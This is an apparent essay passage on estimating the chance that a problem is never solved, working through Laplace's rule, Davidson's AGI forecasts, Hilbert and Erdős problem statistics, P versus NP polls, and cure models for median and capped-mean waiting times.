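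The 74% also depends on counting trials in years. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a one-half chance of success whether a trial is a year or a month. If the forecaster counts the 25 failed years as 300 failed months, S falls to 1/301 and the probability of "never" rises to 97%. A forecaster who chooses b avoids this by converting b to the new unit. A b of 99 years becomes 1,188 months, and S is 80% in either unit (99/124 or 1,188/1,488).

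Laplace's rule also gives a surprisingly low chance of success next year once the forecaster allows for "never". Its hazard for a solvable problem in year 26 is 1/27, or 3.7%, nearly five times the 0.8% that a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives. Multiplying each hazard by the corresponding probability that the problem is solvable reduces the chances to 0.95% and 0.70%. The gap narrows because Laplace's rule gives a solvable problem a higher chance of early success, so 25 years of failure are stronger evidence that the problem is impossible.

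### Davidson's table

Davidson used this kind of mixture to test how much his AGI forecasts depended on the assumption that AGI is possible. He counted calendar years from 1956, which gives 64 failed years by 2020, and assumed one virtual success. He then compared a forecast that started with a 0% probability that AGI is impossible with one that started at 20%. His forecasts date from 2021 and deliberately ignore AI researchers' achievements, so the AGI dates are now outdated, but the method still applies to any problem with a known number of failed years.

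| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, starting from 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/200 | 25% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

For example, in the row for 1/50, b is 49, so S(64) is 49/113, or 43%. The initial odds of "impossible" are 1/4, and dividing by 43% raises them to 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. If AGI is possible, the chance of getting it in the 16 years after 2020 is 16/129, or 12%. Multiplying this by the 63% probability that it is possible gives 7.9%.

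As the first-trial probability rises, the weight on "impossible" climbs steadily, but the forecast for 2036 goes up and then comes down. A higher first-trial probability makes success by 2036 more likely if AGI is possible. It also makes 64 years of failure harder to explain unless AGI is impossible, and beyond a certain point this matters more. With Davidson's settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

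12.8b/((b + 80)(b + 12.8)),

which is greatest when b is 32. That is a first-trial probability of 1/33, and the forecast there is 8.2%.

Davidson concluded that a 20% initial weight pushes the forecast towards a range of 3% to 10%, and not much below it, no matter how large the first-trial probability. This is right for the high values in his table but not for values above about 1/4. Under Laplace's rule the weight on "impossible" reaches 94% by 2020 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.1%. (He has elsewhere given 92% and 1.6% for this case, but the formula does not reproduce those figures.)

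The result also depends on which years count as failures. If serious work on AGI began in 2000, there had been only 20 years of failure by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, those failures raise the weight on "impossible" from 20% to 45%, compared with 67% for a start in 1956. Measuring effort in computing power can raise the weight more than counting calendar years does, because the amount that researchers used grew so fast. One of Davidson's rules based on computing power had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, so its failure to arrive raises the weight from 20% to 33%. Counting calendar years with his preferred first-trial probability of 1/300 raises it to 23%.

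In his final forecasts, Davidson gave "impossible" an initial weight of 10% in the central and high cases and 20% in the low case. He used these weights partly to cover the view that AGI needs so many separate breakthroughs that a century of effort would almost certainly not be enough. Treating such an extremely hard problem as impossible makes little difference over 64 years, since failure is almost certain either way. It matters more over longer periods, because further work could still solve the problem. A cleaner method is to reserve q for impossibility and give the extremely hard case its own weight and a very low first-trial probability.

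### Do large updates count against a high first-trial probability?

Davidson thought it implausible that the failure to build AGI by 2020 should raise the probability that AGI is impossible to 52% or 67%. He considered this strong evidence against first-trial probabilities of 1/20 or more, and weak evidence against those between 1/100 and 1/20.

The argument adds less than it seems to. For a given starting weight, the size of the update depends only on S(64). With a first-trial probability of 1/10, S(64) is 12%, so the forecaster believes a solvable AGI problem had only a 12% chance of staying open until 2020. Anyone who finds the 67% too high must think either that 12% is too low or that the 20% starting weight was too high. There may be good reasons to think 12% is too low, such as the long history of other ambitious technologies, which Davidson had already used to choose his first-trial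 probability. But then the result depends on those reasons, and the column for "impossible" only restates them.

A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. If 12% looks too low only because everyone knows that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the forecaster has already used that failure to choose the first-trial probability and will use it again to update q. Davidson warned against this when discussing how to combine several forecasting rules, writing that a forecaster should not give a rule a small initial weight on the grounds that it predicts a high probability of early success.

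Combining several update rules, each with a different first-trial probability, also shrinks the update towards "impossible". The 67% comes from a forecaster who allows only two possibilities, that AGI is impossible or that it has a first-trial probability of exactly 1/10. After 64 years of failure, all the probability that the 1/10 rule loses goes to "impossible". Davidson examined a forecaster who starts with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 and no weight on "impossible". By 2020 the weights are 7.4%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights never changed.

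If the forecaster instead gives "impossible" 20% and splits the other 80% equally between the same three values, the average of S(64) over the three is 56%, and the weight on "impossible" rises to 31%, less than half of 67%. Failure cuts the weight on the high first-trial probability, 1/10, from 27% to 5%, so the forecaster doesn't have to exclude it in advance. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid relying on a single high value, but not a reason to avoid including one among several.

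The starting weight, q, also matters. Someone with strong reasons to think that AGI is possible should start with a small q, rather than choose a large one and then object to how much it grows. If q starts at 1% and the first-trial probability is 1/10, the years of failure raise q to 8% by 2020.

A forecaster can compare first-trial probabilities by how likely each made the failure to develop AGI by 2020. If AGI is certainly possible, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies an 82% chance of that failure and 1/10 implies 12%, so the failure favours 1/300 by nearly seven to one. If the forecaster assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible, the two chances become 86% and 30%, and the ratio drops below three to one. Allowing for impossibility weakens the evidence against a high first-trial probability because it offers another explanation of the failure. The failure still counts against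 1/10, but less strongly than Davidson's table suggests.

### Proofs of impossibility

The formula for q_n assumes that a problem with no solution stays open forever. But somebody may prove that it has no solution, as Wantzel did for trisection. When a problem is still open after n years, people have found neither a solution nor a proof of impossibility, and both facts are evidence about whether it can be solved.

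Let S_impossible(n) be the probability that a problem with no solution still lacks a proof of impossibility after n years. A problem can now be unresolved after n years in two ways, with total probability q × S_impossible(n) + (1 − q)S(n). The odds form of Bayes' rule then gives

q_n/(1 − q_n) = q/(1 − q) × S_impossible(n)/S(n).

If nobody ever proves impossibility, S_impossible(n) is 1 and the earlier formula applies. If unsolvable problems are proved impossible at the same rate as solvable ones are solved, the ratio is 1, and more years without either result leave the probability that a solution exists unchanged. If proofs of impossibility come faster than solutions, those years raise that probability.

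A correct proof of impossibility would raise the probability of "never" to 1. A forecaster who thinks such a proof might arrive this year therefore has to lower that probability a little if the year ends without one. Failure to find a solution raises it, so the net effect depends on whether a proof or a solution was more likely to appear.

The next table applies the correction to the 25-year example with q = 10%. Both kinds of waiting time use b/(b + n), but each has its own first-trial probability.

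| First-trial probability of a solution, if one exists | q_25 if nobody can prove impossibility | First-trial probability of an impossibility proof: 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 74% | 73% | 70% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 11% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1/300 | 11% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% |

The correction is small in most of the table, because neither a solution nor a proof of impossibility was likely within 25 years. It is large only where proofs of impossibility come very quickly, as with questions that experts can usually settle in an afternoon. If such a question has been open for 25 years, it is almost certainly not impossible for any simple reason.

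Failure to find a solution is stronger evidence of impossibility when nobody is also trying to prove impossibility. Nobody before Descartes suggested that the impossibility of trisection was something to prove, so for most of the problem's history S_impossible was close to 1 and failed constructions counted almost in full as evidence of impossibility. Once mathematicians look for both a solution and a proof of impossibility, failures to find the proof offset some of the failures to find a solution. A forecaster should therefore ask how much of the past work aimed at each.

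The correction also changes the long-run limit of q_n. Without it, q_n approaches 1 for every positive q. With it, if solutions have a first-trial probability of 1/300 and proofs of impossibility have one of 1/100, the ratio S_impossible(n)/S(n) approaches 99/299, and an initial q of 10% falls towards 3.5%.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that every impossible problem eventually gets a proof of impossibility. This is too strong, because for any given set of axioms some impossible tasks have no such proof. Suppose that 20% of impossible problems can never be proved impossible, and that proofs for the rest come at the same rate as solutions to solvable problems, with a first-trial probability of 1/100. If the probability of "never" starts at 10%, it is still about 10% after 25 years. It rises to 25% after 1,000 years and 70% after 10,000, because problems drop out once they are solved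 or proved impossible, and those that can never be settled make up more of what remains.

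## What past problems show about how often the answer is "never"

A forecaster cannot estimate q from the failed years, so the obvious source for a starting value is the record of similar problems. The forecaster needs a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, because a list compiled afterwards from famous solutions leaves out the failures and would put q at zero whatever its true value. Mathematics has two lists that come close. One is Hilbert's, from 1900, and the other is the set of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which are scattered through more than a thousand papers.

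### Hilbert's 23 problems

The Simons Foundation gives each of Hilbert's problems a status as of 2026.

| Status | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 7 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 | 5 |
| It's complicated | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 | 7 |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 | 3 |
| Too vague | 4 | 1 |

After 126 years, fewer than a third of Hilbert's problems have a clear verdict, and several of the other labels can be disputed. Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin settled one reading of the fifth problem in the early 1950s, but a more general reading is still open. Vladimir Arnold and Andrey Kolmogorov answered the 13th in one sense in 1957, but mathematicians have since found hints in Arnold's work that Hilbert meant something broader. Experts disagree about whether work published in 2020 finishes the 15th. Problems 19, 20 and 23 share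 one entry, so three of the seven "it's complicated" labels come from a single judgement.

None of these labels means "never", so the forecaster has to look at what happened to each problem. The tenth is the clearest case, because the process Hilbert asked for does not exist. The first, the continuum hypothesis, can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. The second asked for a proof that arithmetic is free of contradictions. Gödel showed that nobody can prove this from the standard axioms of arithmetic alone, but Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 with a principle that goes beyond them. Whether the second problem was impossible therefore depends on which methods Hilbert would have accepted. Counting only the tenth gives one problem out of 23, or 4%, and counting all three gives 13%.

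These figures count a disproof as a success. The third, 14th and 21st problems fell to counterexamples, so someone who wanted a positive answer in every case would have been disappointed by up to six of the 23, or 26%. (For the third, Hilbert himself suspected that the answer was negative and asked for a proof of that, so by his own wording Dehn gave him what he wanted.)

The 21st problem also shows that a tally can be wrong for decades. Josip Plemelj published what people took to be a solution in 1908, and any count would have put the problem among the positive answers until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990.

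Twenty-three problems is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, three out of 23 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 34% (95% interval). But it is far from random, because Hilbert opened his list with two questions about the foundations of mathematics, where independence is most likely.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in 2023. Volunteers keep a status label for each problem in a public data file. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted the labels as of 17 October 2026.

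| Label | Problems | Share of 1,221 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 336 | 27.5% |
| Disproved | 139 | 11.4% |
| Otherwise solved | 101 | 8.3% |
| Independent of ZFC | 3 | 0.2% |
| Not provable in ZFC | 3 | 0.2% |
| Not disprovable in ZFC | 6 | 0.5% |
| Decidable, falsifiable or verifiable | 40 | 3.3% |
| Open | 593 | 48.6% |

"Not provable" and "not disprovable" each establish only half of independence. If a claim is not provable in ZFC, someone might still refute it. The continuum hypothesis would have been labelled "not disprovable" between Gödel's result of 1938 and Cohen's of 1963. So three of the 1,221 problems are certainly independent, and up to nine more may be. The 40 problems in the next row are still unsettled, but a finite computation could in principle settle them, at least in one direction. For problem 580, such a computation is known to exist but may be too long for any computer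 to finish.

The 12 problems with ZFC labels are easy to miss because Willems groups them with the open problems, while Bloom's website colours them green, as solved. A reader who saw only the totals from either source would conclude that every Erdős problem is either answered or still waiting for an answer. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, raised the mismatch in an online discussion about which problems to count as open. Bloom replied that for many problems, deciding when they count as solved is partly a matter of taste, for example when someone has proved a claim for all large numbers and only a finite check remains.

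Of all the problems in the file, 0.2% are labelled independent and 1.0% have one of the three ZFC labels. Leaving out the problems that nobody has settled makes the comparison fairer and raises these shares to 0.5% (3 of 579) and 2.0% (12 of 588). Both are still well below Hilbert's 13%, probably because of the subject matter. Erdős worked mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, whereas most known examples of independence from ZFC concern infinite sets.

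As with Hilbert's list, the rate of "never" is much higher if only a proof counts as success. Of the 475 Erdős problems that ended in a proof or a disproof, 29% ended in a disproof. Experts do not always foresee which conjectures will be disproved. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, until an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026.

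### The surge of 2025 and 2026

Since the autumn of 2025, people have been using AI systems to work through the Erdős problems in bulk. This sudden increase in effort makes the database more useful for estimating q, because it tests whether problems that looked stuck really were.

Willems counts 177 existing problems whose status volunteers changed to resolved between September 2025 and 17 October 2026. The resolved share of the database rose from 35.5% to 47.2%, but the number of unresolved problems also rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because the database grew by 229 problems over the same period. Not all of the 177 were AI successes, and Willems warns that his dates do not show which model, if any, helped.

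A problem's status also changes when somebody finds an old solution. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI tools had helped with around 100 Erdős problems, at first by locating existing solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a team led by Google DeepMind that solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine others. On Christmas morning 2025, two enthusiasts announced an AI proof of problem 333, and within hours someone else pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977.

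None of the surge's 177 results were independence results, because Willems counts a problem as resolved only if someone has proved, disproved or otherwise solved it. His charts give no dates for the ZFC labels, but their totals put an upper limit on how many could have been added during the surge. If all three "independent" labels had been added then, they would make up 3 of 180 results, or 1.7%. If all 12 ZFC labels had been, the share would be 6.3%. The true figures are probably lower, since all three labels were already in use by February 2026.

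The low count partly reflects what people were looking for. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a benchmark of 68 problems chosen from the 652 then open, accepts only a proof or a disproof, so an AI system that showed a problem to be independent would get no credit. The surge also favoured easy problems. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) put the success rate of AI attempts at 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier ones. In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model behind its October 2026 release about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups dealt with one problem, some 3,600 problems produced nothing to publish. These failed attempts do not show whether a problem is hard, independent or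 impossible.

Still, the surge is some evidence against a high q. In September 2025, 640 problems were unresolved. Over the next thirteen months, people found answers to a number of problems equal to more than a quarter of that total.

### The P versus NP polls

People who work on a problem may know things about it that a tally leaves out. The most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. William Gasarch, of the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on when they expect it to be settled. He published the results in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012) and *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019).

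| Poll | Respondents | Answered "never" | Share | Expected independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 4 |
| 2012 | 152 | 5 | 3% | 5 |
| 2019 | 124 | 11 | 9% | 0 |

Small differences between the polls mean little. In 2002 only 79 people answered the question about timing, and counting only them raises that year's share to 6%. In 2019 Gasarch switched from free-form emails to an online form. He suspected that people felt obliged to tick one of the boxes, which may explain why nobody chose independence. The 2019 answers about timing add up to 132, eight more than the number of respondents.

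The comments show that people meant different things by "never". Stephen Fenner, who answered "never" in 2002, thought that many simple statements have proofs too long for anyone to find. He did not think the problem was independent. Moez Abdel-Gawad answered "never" in 2012 because he thought the question was losing practical relevance and people had already given it their best thinking. In 2019, William Hoza doubted that anyone would prove that P and NP differ and hoped someone would prove that no such proof exists. Only Hoza's answer is about q as defined here. Fenner describes a solution beyond anyone's reach, and Abdel-Gawad mostly describes researchers giving up. In 2002, Francisco Antonio Doria expected the problem to be independent but still gave 2005 as the date it would be resolved.

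The share of people who answer "never" also doesn't measure the probability that the question will never be settled. If every respondent thought that probability was 30%, they could all still reasonably name a year. These experts have also predicted dates poorly. In 2002, 17 of them expected an answer before 2020, and all 17 were wrong.

The polls also predate OpenAI's announcement of a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, in late October 2026. The hypothesis is a stronger version of the claim that P and NP differ, so refuting it would not settle P versus NP, but it could easily change how respondents answered a fourth poll.

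### Cure models and the need for long follow-up

Tallies and polls both depend on somebody's judgement of what counts as "never". A forecaster might hope to avoid this by estimating q from dates alone. The share of problems still open falls towards q over time, so a graph of that share should level off at q.

Medical statisticians had the same idea about cancer. In 1949 John Boag estimated the proportion of patients whom treatment had cured. His model assumed that these patients would never die of the disease and that the others' survival times followed a standard curve. Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage published a similar model in 1952, with a constant death rate from cancer among the patients who were not cured. Both are called cure models, and the cured patients in them correspond to impossible problems.

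A cure model works well when doctors follow patients for much longer than the disease usually takes to return. Suppose half of the uncured patients who are still well relapse each year. After ten years, only 0.1% of the uncured remain free of relapse, so nearly everyone who is still well has been cured.

With shorter follow-up the data can't determine q at all. Let F(t) be the share of problems still open t years after someone posed them, and suppose that the records stop at T years. Choose any number q* between 0 and F(T), and define

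S*(t) = (F(t) − q*)/(1 − q*).

This S* starts at 1, never rises, and stays at or above zero up to year T, so it is a valid survival function for solvable problems over that period. Putting it into the mixture gives q* + (1 − q*)S*(t), which equals F(t). Every q* in the range therefore fits the records perfectly. If 49% of problems are still open when the records stop at 100 years, any q from 0 to 49% is compatible with them.

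More data from the same 100 years would make the estimate of F more precise but would not narrow the range. To narrow it, the forecaster has to assume a shape for S or wait until almost every solvable problem is solved. Assuming a shape is risky because the estimate of q then depends on how the assumed curve behaves beyond the data. Waiting is safer, but even a long flat stretch can mislead. If some problems are solvable but have a hazard of only 1 in 10,000 a year, about 90% of them will still be open after 1,000 years, and on a graph they will look like impossible ones.

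### How long conjectures stay open

Two studies have measured waiting times for mathematical conjectures, both using lists from Wikipedia. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes the study by the research group AI Impacts, which collected its conjectures in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for data in which some cases are unfinished. For each age, the method calculates what fraction of the conjectures known to have stayed open that long remained open beyond it. Multiplying these fractions together gives the survival curve. The result closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.6% a year.

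The estimated curve falls to zero at 750 years because the conjecture with the longest record was resolved. A Kaplan–Meier curve falls to zero whenever this happens, so the zero is not evidence that every conjecture is eventually resolved. If that one conjecture were still open, the curve would end in a plateau above zero. AI Impacts left the final point out when fitting the exponential because the software could not handle a zero, and it warned that the last hundred years of the curve rest on few data points.

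Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used 144 conjectures with known dates, of which 60 had been proved or disproved by January 2012. Their best simple model was a constant rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years, but they were doubtful about the whole exercise. They also tried three other families of curves, but the data were too sparse to show which fitted best. None of the four families allows any probability for "never", so comparing them could not have detected whether some conjectures will never be settled.

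Most of the conjectures were also young. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. At that rate, only 14% of all the conjectures ever posed would be more than 100 years old, and 0.25% more than 300 years old. A sample of 144 would then include about 19 conjectures more than 100 years old and probably none more than 300 years old. With a half-life of 117 years, matching the ten half-lives of follow-up in the cancer example would take 1,170 years.

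A snapshot of solved and open conjectures gives little information about q. With 2% growth, if every conjecture has a 1% yearly hazard, the share solved at any given date is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one third. The share is also one third if 20% are impossible and the rest have a yearly hazard of 1.43%. The solved conjectures would have taken 33 years on average in the first case and 29 in the second, but with 60 solved conjectures, that gap is only about one standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it.

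Gaps in the lists make matters worse, and they can bias the estimates in different directions. Bergal points out that people are perhaps more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would hide the unsolved ones that a forecaster is looking for. But conjectures often become famous because they are hard. Hisano and Sornette suspected that many conjectures that took only a few years or decades to solve were missing, which would make the typical wait look too long.

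Both studies also assume that problems are solved at a steadier rate than they are now. At 1% a year, about seven of the 640 Erdős problems open in September 2025 would have been resolved in 13 months, but volunteers marked 177 as resolved in that time. Some of those were rediscoveries, and many Erdős problems are easier than the famous conjectures on Wikipedia. Even so, a hazard rate estimated from the twentieth century is a poor guide to how quickly problems will be solved when a computer can attempt hundreds of them in a few weeks.

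P versus NP shows how such estimates can go wrong. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland, writing in *New Scientist*, used 18 solved problems to give it about a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. Hisano and Sornette revised the figure to 41%. A rate of 0.01 a year gives that figure for the whole period from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely, to 2024, so the revision seems not to account for the problem still being open in 2012. For the 12 years that remained, the same rate gives 11%.

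### Two models that fit the same centuries

Two models show the difficulty. In model A, 20% of problems are impossible and each of the others has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, so the share still open after n years is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ. In model B, every problem is solvable and the share still open after n years is 98/(98 + n), which is the form with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/99.

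| Years since posed | Still open, model A | Still open, model B | Chance that an open problem is impossible, model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82% | 80% | 24% |
| 100 | 49% | 49% | 41% |
| 200 | 31% | 33% | 65% |
| 300 | 24% | 25% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 9% | over 99.9% |

For the first 300 years the two curves are never more than three percentage points apart. Even if Hisano and Sornette had followed all 144 of their conjectures for that long, the sampling error would have been about four points, so they could not have told the models apart. Yet under model A a problem still open after 300 years is 84% likely to be impossible, whereas under model B it is certain to be solved if people keep working on it.

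The curves have separated by 1,000 years, but hardly any conjectures have been open that long. The oldest well-known example counts against model A. The honeycomb conjecture, that a grid of hexagons divides a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, dates from 36 BC or earlier, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. The chance that a solvable problem stays open for those 2,034 years is about one in 750 million under model A and 5% under model B.

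The 2,000 years it took to prove the honeycomb conjecture show that solvable problems don't all have a constant 1% hazard, but q could still be above zero. A varying hazard is unsurprising, since very few people were doing mathematics for most of that time. A third model, with 20% of problems impossible and a falling hazard for the rest, would easily fit the honeycomb conjecture.

Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a blog post written with Kenneth Regan, found a related conflict. Under Gott's rule, a conjecture has a 75% chance of staying open for at least another third of its present age. With a constant rate of 0.01 a year, the chance of lasting another 29 years is also about 75%, so the two methods agree for a conjecture that is 87 years old. For older conjectures, the constant rate predicts an earlier solution than Gott's rule. A conjecture that has been open for 100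 years has a 61% chance of staying open for another 50 with the constant rate, 67% under Gott's rule, 77% under model A and 80% under model B. Lipton and Regan concluded that at least one of the two lines of reasoning they compared must be invalid. One possible explanation is that conjectures differ in difficulty, so the average hazard falls with age as the easier ones are solved, even if each conjecture's own hazard never changes.

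Regan later went further in Lipton (2020), *Our Thoughts on P=NP*, saying that P versus NP had been open so long that it was leaving the range where data on other conjectures have any predictive value.

### What the record supports

For a precise mathematical question that either a proof or a disproof would settle, the outcomes support a small but positive q. The Erdős labels suggest about 1% for questions in number theory and combinatorics. For questions about infinite sets or the foundations of mathematics, nearer 10% seems reasonable, although this rests on two or three of Hilbert's problems. If the task is to prove a particular conjecture, the Erdős record suggests starting at about 30% and adjusting for any evidence about that conjecture. The record is least informative about tasks that ask for one method to cover every case. Hilbert's tenth problem and trisecting any angle with compass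 and straightedge were both such tasks and both proved impossible, but they are famous partly for that reason.

All these figures count only the cases proven to be impossible or independent. Some of the open problems may be too, but we can draw only limited conclusions about them, for the reasons given in the argument about follow-up. In the Erdős database, 53% of problems are unresolved on Willems's grouping, so based on the labels alone the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 53%. A forecaster who prefers 1% over 50% is judging that the open problems resemble the settled ones. Recent progress on so many of the open problems makes that more plausible but can't establish it.

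The figures are a poor guide to engineering goals such as fusion power, mainly because the two fields differ in what counts as an answer. A mathematician who fails to prove a conjecture can still succeed by refuting it, but an engineer who fails to build a device has no second way to succeed. An engineering goal is therefore more like "prove this conjecture" or "find a method that always works" than "settle this question", and the mathematical record gives much higher rates of "never" for the first two kinds of task. Independence hardly matters to the engineer, because whether a device works does not depend on what ZFC can prove.

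Engineers can also change the goal. A team that cannot reach 99.999% reliability may settle for 99.9% and announce success, whereas a mathematician who weakens a conjecture has solved a different problem. Engineering goals therefore look more achievable in hindsight than they were as first stated. The available lists have the same bias. Nobody listed 1,221 engineering goals in advance and tracked their outcomes, and Davidson's reference class for AGI contained only technologies that people already considered feasible.

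Bergal also suggests that waiting times for conjectures may be informative about open theoretical problems in AI to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones. A precisely stated theorem about a class of algorithms might qualify. Making a deployed system behave reliably is a different kind of task, so a forecaster has to base q mainly on arguments about whether the particular goal is possible.

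## The expected time to a solution that may not exist

People who ask how long a problem will take to solve often want an average. If a forecaster allows any chance that the problem has no solution, there is no finite average. Other summaries still work, but each leaves out some information, and some ignore the possibility that the problem will never be solved.

### Infinite means

Each year that begins with the problem still open adds one year to the wait. The mean wait is therefore the sum of the chances that the problem is open at the start of each year:

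mean = P(open after 0 years) + P(open after 1 year) + P(open after 2 years) + …

If the probability that the problem is never solved is q, every term is at least q, and infinitely many terms of that size add up to infinity, whether q is 10% or one in a billion. Cure models are the medical version of the same mixture. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) describes them as giving cured patients an event time of infinity, and an average that gives infinity any positive weight is infinite.

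Under Laplace's rule the mean is infinite even when q is zero, because the sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. The sum of b/(b + n) also grows without limit for any b. The mean is finite only with more than one virtual success. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/100 with two virtual successes gives a mean of 199 years. Davidson prefers between half and one virtual success for AGI, and every prior in that range has an infinite mean.

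An infinite mean causes much less trouble in practice under Laplace's rule than with a positive q. Suppose a forecaster caps every wait at a million years. Laplace's rule then gives a mean of only 14 years at the start of work, because the mean grows very slowly as the cap rises. With q = 10%, the mean is about 100,000 years, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that no solution exists.

Ord (2023) argues in *The Lindy Effect* that an infinite mean does not make a distribution unrealistic, because a mean is only a summary, not something anyone observes. He takes more seriously the related worry that such a mean depends entirely on waits far longer than any on record.

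### Summaries that can stay finite

One option is to leave q out and give the mean wait if the problem is solvable. If a solvable problem has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, this mean is 100 years, whether q is 1% or 90%. A reader given only this figure could therefore expect a nearly hopeless problem to be solved in about a century.

Under Laplace's rule even this mean is infinite, unless the forecaster sets a minimum yearly chance for solvable problems. Ord shows that the long tail depends on allowing yearly chances arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster keeps Laplace's uniform prior but rules out yearly chances below one in a thousand, the mean further wait for a solvable problem after 25 failed years is 83 years. With a minimum of one in a million, it is 260 years. Twenty-five years of failure gives little basis for choosing between these minimums, yet the lower one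 triples the mean, while raising the median only from 25 years to 26.

The median is the time by which there is a 50% chance that the problem has been solved. It is much less sensitive to extreme waits than the expected time is, but it does not show how the remaining 50% is divided between a later solution and no solution at all.

The chance of a solution by a stated date always exists, and it counts "never" correctly. After n failed years, the chance of a solution within the next m is

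(1 − q_n) × (1 − S(n + m)/S(n)).

Its weakness is that one date reveals nothing about what happens afterwards, so a forecaster should usually give two or three.

Putter and Andersen recommend the medical equivalent over cure models, partly because it can allow for other events that prevent the one of interest. They used data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. In a cure model that ignored those deaths, the estimated chance of relapse was 13% to 16%, depending on age. Estimates that allowed for the deaths were 11% to 14%.

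In research, a funding cut or a ban can have the same effect as those deaths. The problem that has been open for 25 years, with q = 10% and a first-trial probability of 1/100, has a 39% chance of being solved within the next century if work continues throughout. If there is also a 1% chance each year that work ends for good, the chance of a solution falls to 27%.

A forecaster who wants an average can cap the wait at a horizon. Medical statisticians call this the restricted mean survival time. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* defines it as the expected value of the event time or a chosen cut-off, whichever is smaller. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the cut-off. With a horizon of H years, an impossible problem contributes H, so the capped mean is

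q_n × H + (1 − q_n) × (capped mean if solvable).

The capped mean is always finite, but it depends heavily on the horizon H. With q = 10%, Laplace's rule gives the 25-year problem a capped mean of 85 years for a horizon of 100 years and 768 years for a horizon of 1,000 years. The capped mean also treats a solution that arrives just after the horizon the same as one that never arrives.

### The median further wait

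For the family with one virtual success, the median has a simple formula. After n failed years, the chance that a solvable problem stays open for another m is (b + n)/(b + n + m). Including the possibility that no solution exists, the median further wait is the m that satisfies

q_n + (1 − q_n)(b + n)/(b + n + m) = 1/2.

Rearranging gives b + n + m = 2(1 − q_n)(b + n)/(1 − 2q_n). Subtracting b + n from both sides leaves

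m = (b + n)/(1 − 2q_n).

When q_n is zero, this is the familiar b + n. As q_n approaches one half, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the median grows without limit. Once q_n reaches one half, there is no median, because the chance of a solution never gets to 50%. An object with any positive chance of lasting forever has an infinite mean lifespan, but its median lifespan is finite until that chance reaches one half. Ord writes in a footnote that both are infinite if an object might last forever, which is not always true of the median.

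When q_n is close to 50%, small differences of opinion about its value change the median greatly. Suppose b + n is 124. The median is 620 years if q_n is 40% and 6,200 years if q_n is 49%, and it does not exist if q_n is 50%. Yet raising q_n from 49% to 50% lowers the chance of a solution in the next ten years only from 3.8% to 3.7%.

Years of failure also lengthen the median remaining wait faster when the problem may never be solved. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and q = 10%, the median remaining wait rises from 124 years at the start of work to 164 years after 25 years of failure. That is an increase of 40 years, compared with 25 years if q is zero.

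### The 25-year example completed

The table applies these summaries to the problem that has been open for 25 years. All the waits run from now.

| First-trial probability | q | Median further wait | Chance within ten years | Mean further wait, capped at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0 | 26 years | 28% | 41 years |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 10% | none | 7.1% | 85 years |
| 1/10 | 0 | 34 years | 23% | 47 years |
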